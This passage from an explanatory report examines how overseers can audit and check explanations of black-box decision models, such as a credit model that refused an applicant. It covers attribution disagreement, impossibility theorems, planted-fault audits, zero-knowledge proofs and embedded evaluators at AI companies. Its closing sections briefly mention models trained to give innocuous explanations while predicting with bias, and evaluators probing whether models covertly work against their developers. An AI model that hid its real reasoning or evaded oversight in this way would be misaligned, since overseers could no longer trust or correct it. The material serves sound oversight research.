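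They then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four data sets. The methods disagreed more on German credit data with 20 features than on COMPAS data with seven, and at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top features in the same positions. But LIME and SHAP largely agreed when they explained images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

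In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A lender with conflicting explanations could choose whichever was easiest to defend.

The methods gave different results for Ana because they measure different things, so their disagreement does not prove that one of them failed. Sometimes the cause of a disagreement is harder to identify. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines what happens to SHAP and LIME when a model receives ages in bands instead of exact numbers. The size of the change in SHAP's attribution to age correlated with the size of the change in the model's output at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about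 0.10 for LIME. One possible reason is that LIME's linear model includes a constant, which can absorb a general rise or fall in the output. Another is that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from sample to sample, which could hide a real effect. The experiment could not separate these possibilities, so LIME's apparent stability may not be a strength.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. This could spare developers some confusion. But an overseer should not treat the resulting agreement as independent confirmation that the explanations are correct, because the developer has trained the model to produce it.

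### Impossibility results

People commonly read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe for a large class of methods. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case in question. These methods share two properties:

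- Completeness is another name for Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average.
- Linearity means that if a model simply adds together separate functions of each feature, the attribution to a feature depends only on that feature's own function.

Suppose a model scores applicants only by income, gives 0.5 to someone who earns 34,000, and gives an average of 0.4 across the reference population. Completeness requires the attribution to income to be 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. This is true whether the score rises or falls with income around 34,000, because the scores of people with very different incomes can keep the average at 0.4. The attribution combines the model's behavior near the applicant's income with its behavior far from it, but the applicant usually cares about the behavior nearby.

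The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the reference population includes some people outside the range in question. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are usually flexible enough.

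Suppose an overseer uses an attribution to decide whether extra income would raise or lower the score. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting that it would lower the score, and specificity the probability of correctly finding that it would not, each calculated for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any test based only on the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

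Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models the overseer considers possible, so it does not show that SHAP is wrong about any particular lender's model. It does not apply to linear models, nor to a yes-or-no feature such as Ana's move, because the proof needs a feature with more than a few values. But her attribution of +0.18 for income was misleading in the same way.

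Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether ordinary trained models avoid the worst case, using neural networks they trained on five tabular data sets, one of them about credit approval, and three image data sets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

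They recommend choosing a precise question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, the question is whether a 5% change in any of ten features can alter the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits a narrow question much better than a search through 2,500 variables.

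Later, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposed attributing the output to groups of features instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. For example, a lender might retrain a credit model 20 times with different random starting points and find that income is the main factor about half the time and debt-to-income ratio the other half.

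Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties. That may help someone studying which features matter in general, but Ana needs to know about the model that refused her, and the average may not describe any single model. Faithfulness to that model should come before stability. Instability still matters when the lender tries to justify the refusal, because a reason that depends on a random starting point is a poor basis for denying someone a loan.

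Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the doubts to more kinds of explanation. They begin with all the functions that could have produced the decision and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call an explanation informative only if the remaining functions are less complex as a group than the original set, measured by how well they could fit random labels. By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if the black box could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree.

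The standard is demanding. Günther and colleagues conclude that without further assurances, one cannot deduce anything tangible from current local explanations. This conclusion seems too strong for a counterfactual that the overseer has checked. "You would have got the loan if you had not moved" answers Ana's question, even though it reveals almost nothing about how the model treats other people.

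They also identify assurances that would make explanations informative. The developer could establish that the model is a shallow decision tree, or that its output cannot change too sharply. Or the developer could state that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. For example, Ana's lender could state that moving leads to refusal for everyone who earns between 30,000 and 40,000, which would give a regulator a specific claim to test on other applicants.

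## Finding faults in a black box through explanations

An overseer who receives a faithful explanation still has to use it to find faults in the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez expected explanations to help with this, arguing that methods that try to show every factor in a decision let people discover flaws nobody had thought to look for. They also described a failure of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. Many of these maps looked much the same for a trained network as for an untrained one, and researchers had missed this partly because the maps highlighted what they expected to see. Kim and Doshi-Velez therefore called for experiments on which explanations help people identify faults.

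### Planting a fault on purpose

Experiments on finding faults through explanations need models whose faults are already known. If an auditor examines a real lender's model and reports three problems, nobody can say how many others the auditor missed. Researchers therefore add one known fault to some copies of a model, leave other copies unchanged, and don't tell the auditor which are which. They then count how many planted faults the auditor finds and how many of the reported problems are not in the model. The second count is necessary because an auditor who reported every feature as faulty would never miss a fault.

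Suppose researchers had planted the rule about moving in the model that refused Ana. An auditor who reports that higher earners lose their loans by moving has found the fault. One who reports that the model refuses people on low incomes has described the model accurately but missed the fault, and one who reports a penalty for older applicants has raised a false alarm.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied this design to image classifiers. They altered the training images so that every image in one class carried an irrelevant signal (a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85%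 of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

Attribution maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for normal models that ignored it. They did badly with the blur even when Adebayo and colleagues knew to look for it. For images without the tag, most maps gave no clear sign that the model had learned to rely on it.

In a further test, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. When people received neither explanations nor a warning about irrelevant signals, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. With any of three types of explanation, it was 3, which is still not a rejection. One type, which showed influential training examples, also lowered the normal model's rating to 3. Among people who had received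 a warning, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty model (median 2). TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so it suits an auditor who already has a suspicion.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the signal in advance. It proposed a score for comparing all types of explanation method on this task. A good score would be encouraging, but an overseer also needs someone to notice the difference and understand what it means.

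### An audit of 32 stroke models

A much larger planted-fault test comes from Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and it had only query access. Liu and Yang used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, from 25 facts about each patient. This gave eight clean models. They then made three faulty copies of each by adding an extra amount δ (delta) to the log-odds:

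f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

- For an under-predicted subgroup, δ was −1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women with one particular type of stroke. A patient whose predicted risk should have been 73% would get 50%.
- For a reversed risk factor, δ was −2 times the factor's own contribution, so a symptom that had added 0.5 to the log-odds now subtracted 0.5.
- For an implausible step, δ was +1 or −1 for everyone above an arbitrary cut-off, such as an age of 69.

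GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. It could write code to send invented patients to the model and receive log-odds, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. Its task was to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first audit and had a program apply them.

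| Planted flaw | Audits in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 (96%) | 24 of 24 |

All three misses were on one model, in which a symptom called visuospatial disorder lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. The reversed effect was the smallest tested, at 0.29, while the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the evidence amounts to 24 independent tests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%.

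The script in the last column is an ordinary program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison. It also used only queries, with which it searched for subgroups with unexpected predictions, checked the direction of ten established risk factors and looked for the largest step in each continuous input. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw they had planted and gave it the list of risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge. But the prompt gave GPT-6 Astra a large hint too. The experiment does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would do with a kind of flaw that nobody had named, where an overseer would most need something better than a script.

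GPT-6 Astra also reported a great many other problems. Of its 1,132 reports, Liu and Yang could check 1,089 against the models:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real, but smaller than the threshold of 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The last three rows make up the 60% that failed the check, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. They sorted the failures into these groups only after seeing the results. Most were small steps in the predictions, which are unavoidable in models built from decision trees because their output changes in jumps. It would therefore be unfair to call 60% of the reports false, but a regulator who had to investigate them all would still waste a lot of time.

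The order in which an audit lists problems helps, up to a point. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was listed first. However, 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not in the model. An overseer doesn't know beforehand whether a model is clean, so it can treat the top item only as the first thing to check, which takes a few more queries, and not as a finding.

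A report can also describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang removed relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held, close to the 30% for a simple statistical search. Most of the unexpected relationships were noise the models had learned. A lender that justified a refusal by pointing to a surprising pattern in its model would need separate evidence that the pattern was real.

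### A surrogate with 128 terms

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates matched the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates fitted by an analyst. Astra's surrogates were most faithful for logistic regression (0.995) and least faithful for neural networks (0.941). For the two clean networks, seeing the weights made little difference to R² (0.951 with them and 0.947 without).

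This fidelity required longer surrogates, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. A term could be a weight multiplied by an input, a weight that applied only above a cut-off, or a weight on the product of two inputs. If a 78-year-old patient asked how much her age had counted, someone would have to add up the basic term for age, a term for each cut-off she had passed and a term for each product that included age. Querying the model with a different age would be quicker.

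A regulator with a computer could do more with such a surrogate. It could calculate predictions for any group of patients without going back to the company, or pick out every term that involves sex and test those on the model. Liu and Yang likewise describe the surrogates as something to test, not something a clinician can take in at a glance. Even for a regulator, the list of problems was probably more useful than the surrogate, because it described the planted flaw in words.

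The analyst's shorter surrogates had a more serious weakness, because they had no term that could express the flaws in the eight planted subgroups. They only added up separate effects, apart from two combinations chosen in advance, and neither combination matched any of those subgroups. Yet their R² was at least 0.904 for every model. A regulator that received one of these surrogates with its fidelity score would have had little reason to suspect that, for instance, the model underestimated the risk for a group of women.

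### People looking for mistakes

GPT-6 Astra could experiment on each model, whereas most people who receive an explanation can only read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights could have seen why, but in the first two experiments they corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction.

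Unfaithful explanations cannot account for this result, because participants saw the actual weights of a simple model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

Researchers at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 adults (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, *Credit where credit is due*, 2025). They showed each person five applications and asked whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision. Three of the refusals were mistakes. In one, the algorithm had used a record of debt collection that the applicant's profile contradicted. In another, it had refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of a single feature.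 In the third, it had ignored relevant features, including an income of £280,000. The table gives the share of people who challenged each mistake.

| Mistake | Explanation of the available data | Data used, with importance of each feature | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant features ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

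People who learned how the algorithm worked were slightly better at spotting wrong data but worse at spotting bad reasoning. In every group, more than 90% judged the two correct decisions correctly, so the people in the first column were not simply challenging everything. In the first group, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision. The figure was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the groups that learned about the algorithm's logic, even though they were worse at spotting bad reasoning.

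Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it but did not ask whether it was a good rule. If Ana were told that the lender refuses recent movers, she could easily do the same, confirming that she had recently moved without questioning the rule. Every group in the experiment received an explanation, and real applicants may object more readily than people who are imagining a refusal. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that a true explanation naturally leads people to question the decision.

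These participants, like those in the more recent studies below, were members of the public. A bank examiner who reviews models for a living might do better, but these experiments cannot establish that.

### Faults that an explanation leaves out

People find a fault more easily when the explanation names something they already consider wrong. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, built lending models biased against women and tested them on 350 people. Some models used gender directly, and others used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Explanations listing each feature's contribution helped people recognise the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university.

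Recognising the bias did not make people's decisions fairer. In both versions, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who did not, perhaps because the explanations helped them rationalise the model's predictions. In the university version, people who saw explanations noticed the unfairness and approved more women once Goyal and colleagues had also told them that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. An attribution does not contain that last fact, which comes from comparing universities with gender. Likewise, if most recent movers were under 30, Ana could learn that her move had counted against her without realising that the rule mainly affected young people.

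An actor can also deliberately leave a fault out of an explanation. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, made a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. Eighty-three people each saw eight candidates. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy figures, charts and similar candidates' real results, which were accurate but didn't help in judging fairness.

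The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. The experiment shows that an actor can hide a crude and serious fault without lying. It does not show that attributions would have failed here, because the explanations deliberately omitted measures of feature importance.

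The way the same information is presented may also matter. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a small study in which people identified biased hate-speech classifications better when attributions showed only the size of each word's influence than when they also showed its direction.

The opposite approach is to state the fault outright. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions, sometimes with a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias beside its recommendation. Participants' decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity when they saw the chart than when they decided alone. But the improvement over seeing the recommendation without the chart was marginal, and the bias figures came from a random number generator. In real use, someone would have to measure the AI's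 bias first.

### Where a plain test does as well

Measuring bias often requires no explanation of the model. Correll and colleagues note that a chi-squared test, which checks whether results differ between groups by more than chance, would have exposed their model's dependence on race and gender. Even a table of its predictions by race and gender would have shown that it predicted every Black man would fail. An overseer who wants to know how unequal the outcomes are doesn't need to build a surrogate first. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) makes this point about reconstructing a model to audit it, but adds that standard audits give no readable account of how the model discriminates.

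An auditor who suspects a single feature can test it directly by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. With Ana's lender, changing whether someone has moved would change the decision for 600 of the 1,000 applicants, so five randomly chosen pairs would expose the rule about 99% of the time. If a feature mattered for only 1% of applicants, the auditor would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting it.

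In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out when explanations can reduce the number of queries needed, assuming that the company answers truthfully. Explanations help most when the model is linear with an approval threshold. A counterfactual, the nearest case with the opposite decision, then differs from the original in every feature that has a nonzero weight, so a single one shows whether the model uses the suspected feature. An anchor, another type of explanation, describes a region in which the decision stays the same. Anchors save no queries in the worst case, although they saved many in the paper's experiments.

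The result for counterfactuals requires a linear model. Ana's lender does not use one, so a counterfactual that leaves moving unchanged would not prove that moving never matters. Paired tests require no assumption about the model's form.

Plain tests can miss faults too, because someone has to choose what to test. Kim and Doshi-Velez point out that monitoring outcomes can catch small disparities that add up over many loans, which a person reading explanations may miss. But the monitors must usually decide in advance which groups to compare, and they probably wouldn't think to include recent movers. An explanation of Ana's refusal could suggest that comparison, even if the regulator then used paired tests to confirm the disparity.

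A tester can also choose the right feature but change it in a way that fails to reveal bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) examined language models on tasks that included credit scoring. A test that changed explicit mentions of gender in the inputs suggested little bias, but altering the models' internal representation of gender suggested substantial bias in most of them. A new query test that used masculine and feminine names confirmed the risk. The original test missed it because many other words can convey gender.

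Looking inside the model does not always help either. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in language models that answered medical questions, then had an AI agent look for them. With query access, the agent found racial bias the easiest to identify and age bias the hardest. Access to the models' internals helped it identify racial bias but made age bias harder to identify. On one model with an age bias, every audit that used only queries scored at least 3 out of 5 for identifying the bias, while every audit in which the agent could also alter the model's internal activity scored 1.

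## What the overseer can see and how it can check the answer

Suppose the lender writes Ana a fuller letter, saying that the model refused her because she had recently moved and that she would otherwise have got the loan. The lender adds that the surrogate used to produce this explanation matches the model on 98% of refusals, and that people who have recently moved default more often. Any of these claims could be false, and an overseer can test only some of them, depending on what it can see.

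### Levels of access

Access varies by country, by contract and by how willing the actor is to cooperate, but typical cases look like this:

| Overseer | Usually sees | Can test | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | One decision and the letter | Whether the facts about her are right, and whether the stated reason fits the decision | Everything about the model |
| Journalist | Many decisions, collected from applicants | Whether the letters contradict one another, and how groups fare | What the model would do with a changed application |
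| Court | The parties' evidence, and whatever it orders the lender to disclose | Claims that the evidence covers | Whatever neither side has examined |
| Regulator | Outputs for inputs of its choice | "You would otherwise have got the loan", and the 98% | How the lender built the surrogate |
| Contracted auditor | Weights, code and training data, within the contract's scope | The surrogate's method and settings, and the default rates | Anything outside the scope |
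| Embedded evaluator | Internal records, and conversations with staff | Why the lender included the feature, and what staff knew about it | Whatever stays off limits |

Ana can use her single decision to catch a stated reason that contradicts it. If the lender had sent her the income surrogate's rule, which approves everyone who earns at least 30,000, she could have replied that she earns 34,000 and was still refused. But if the stated reason fits the decision, she has no way to find out whether it is true.

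A newspaper that collected letters from 100 randomly chosen refused applicants would find about 13 who earned at least 30,000, all of whom had moved. This would strongly suggest that the model used the move or something that accompanies it, but reporters could not tell which. Kun describes an older method that could help, the audit study. Two testers who are alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers record any difference in treatment over many such pairs. Having testers apply for loans in this way would be a slow and expensive form of query access.

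Courts are the hardest to place in the table, because a judge may see almost nothing or nearly everything, depending partly on how the law treats trade secrets. A regulator with query access can test the lender's counterfactual in two queries, but it cannot tell from the outputs alone whether it is querying the same model that refused Ana. An auditor with the lender's repayment records can check whether recent movers really default more often. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, can also read staff messages about using the feature.

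### When the actor chooses the explanation

Explanation methods developed among people who had little reason to mislead one another. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop of 33 people from industry, law, policy and research. It found that developers were using the methods to debug their own models, and that the methods hardly served outsiders. A developer who is misled by a bad explanation ends up with a worse model, so she wants the most accurate explanation she can get.

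*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls debugging a cooperative context and a disputed loan refusal an adversarial one. Ana may use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender gains most from an explanation she can't contest. The paper argues that the lender can usually find one without lying, because a complicated black box has no single true reason for an output and many explanations of it are defensible. The lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference population and even the model itself.

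In their experiments on the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they compared two models of that data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other, even where both models had reached the same decision. On a diabetes data set, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.

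Ana's lender could fit a linear surrogate to all 1,000 applicants and correctly tell her that income had the largest weight, at +0.9. If Ana produced another surrogate in which moving mattered most, the lender could reply that its own method was equally standard, and a judge would have no principled way to choose between them. Besides selecting a surrogate that suits it, an actor can design one to hide a forbidden ground for the decision.

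Bordt and colleagues add that people learn to trust an expert's explanations over time, because an expert who gives a false one may be found out and lose their trust. An applicant gets one letter and may never deal with the lender again, so the lender risks little by misleading her. The lender risks more by misleading a regulator that returns every year, provided the regulator can detect a false explanation.

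The argument works better against attributions than against counterfactuals. Nobody can prove that +0.9 is the wrong weight for income, but "you would have got the loan if you had not moved" is either true or false of the black box. The lender can still choose which true counterfactual to mention. Another lender's model might approve an applicant if she earned 2,000 more or if she had not moved. If that lender would rather not defend its rule about moving, it would mention only the income. An overseer can deal with this by asking its own questions, such as what would have happened if she had not moved.

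Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with query access should test the decisions directly and ignore the actor's explanations, which are then useless. The explanations are indeed poor evidence, but "useless" goes too far for a lender's model with 2,500 variables, because the examiner has to start somewhere and the lender's explanation is at least a claim to test.

### Checking the answer step by step

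A regulator that doesn't want to rely on the lender's word could proceed as follows:

1. Before the lender decides any applications, the regulator requires it to commit to a particular model and to the method and settings it will use for explanations. The lender can then no longer pick whichever explanation suits it after seeing who has complained.
2. When a dispute arises, the regulator confirms that the model it is auditing is the one in use. It collects past decisions from applicants, not from the lender, and submits the same applications again.
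3. It repeats the queries on the disputed cases. Ana's unchanged application should return "refuse", and the same application without the move should return "approve". The regulator then tries other incomes to see how far the explanation holds.
4. It builds its own surrogate, choosing the cases, the method and the settings itself, and compares it with the lender's.

The number of past decisions needed for the second step depends on how often the two models disagree. Suppose the lender uses its real model for applicants but shows the regulator a model that looks only at income, and the two models disagree on 60 of the 1,000 applicants. A random sample of 50 past decisions would include at least one of those 60 about 96% of the time. If the regulator sampled only refusals, a sample of 21 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A substitute that differed in one case in 1,000 would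 be much harder to catch. The regulator also cannot tell from past decisions whether the lender will switch models tomorrow.

Two surrogates can differ even if neither side cheated, as the earlier comparisons of methods showed. The regulator can often settle the disagreement by querying the black box on cases where the surrogates predict different outputs. If the lender relies on the income surrogate and the regulator's tree also uses whether the applicant has moved, one query about any higher earner who has moved shows that the lender's surrogate is wrong for that case.

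White-box access would let the regulator check the lender's code as well. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner who has the source code and training data can rule out tampering with the explanation method. She can also retrain the system with different settings and generate alternative explanations. But if the lender's model predicts well, she would struggle to argue that the lender should have chosen a different one, even though the choice of model affects the explanations.

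Ana can do almost none of this herself. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out that consistency checks put the whole burden of proof on the customer and require many pairs of decisions and explanations, which an individual customer does not have. They propose that the lender instead prove that it computed the explanation properly.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

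ExpProof combines two cryptographic tools. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot later find different weights that match it.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the secret data are the model's weights, and the statement is that the lender ran the agreed explanation method on the committed model. The lender can always prove this statement if it is true, and has only a negligible chance of convincing the overseer if it is false.

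The explanation method is LIME. For Ana, the procedure would be:

1. The lender commits to its weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. Ana submits her application with a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which variations on her application LIME will use, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The lender returns its decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the choice of variations, the model's output for each one, the weight each receives and the fit of the linear model.
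4. Software on Ana's side checks the proof against the commitment.

Repeating the whole fit inside a proof would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues have the lender prove that its result is close to the best one possible:

l(w) − g(u, v) ≤ ε

Here l(w) is the quantity LIME tries to minimise (the surrogate's error plus a penalty for large weights), calculated for the lender's explanation w. The lender also supplies the numbers u and v, from which anyone can calculate g(u, v), a lower limit on that quantity for any explanation. If l(w) exceeds g(u, v) by at most a small number ε, no other explanation can improve on w by more than ε.

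Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three data sets, two of them about credit. With ordinary LIME and neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes, small enough to email to Ana.

They also tried a version that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains that case. Ordinary LIME can fail when every variation on an application gets the same output, because there is no difference to explain. The new version was at least as faithful, but it raised the average time per proof from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes. All of these models were small. The networks had two layers of 16 units, and the data had at most 23 features, so these times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take for a lender with 2,500 variables.

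A valid proof would show Ana that the lender used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and followed the declared method. It would not show that the explanation was good. A linear surrogate gave her move a weight of −0.5 or −0.8, depending on the neighbourhood used to fit it, and the lender could produce a valid proof for either. So who chooses the settings still matters to the overseer. If the lender chooses them, the commitment only stops it from changing them for each applicant.

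Yadav and colleagues also warn that ExpProof cannot detect a model whose owner has trained it to give innocuous explanations while making biased predictions. Detecting that would require a proof of how the owner trained the model. The proof also doesn't cover anything that happens outside the model. If the lender's minimum credit score had ruled Ana out before the model ran, a valid proof about the model would have no bearing on her rejection. The lender could also prove that it had correctly applied a bad rule.

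### Evaluators inside AI companies

An overseer needs someone inside the company to answer some of the questions that proofs leave open, such as how the company trained its model and what its staff knew. Two developers of large AI models have recently let outside evaluators into their companies to examine how they train, test and monitor their systems, rather than to review individual decisions.

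In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company, which makes the Claude language models, had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. ExpProof, by contrast, assumes that a model's architecture is public.

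Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives readers an opinion on the redaction from a reviewer who has seen the missing text. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions by their scope, their materiality, the reasons Anthropic gave, and the balance between the company's interests and the public's.

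NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may criticise. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish can improve the company's work, but outsiders may not hear about findings the company dislikes.

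OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months on this.
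- METR looks for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outputs.
- Transluce spends six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire analyses the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

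ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. The publication terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are stricter than METR's at Anthropic in one important respect. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

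Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such assessments exist yet. These limits matter because overseers often learn what to look for from unplanned conversations.

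A conflict of interest like the one over explanations also arises in choosing and funding the overseer. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from within, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

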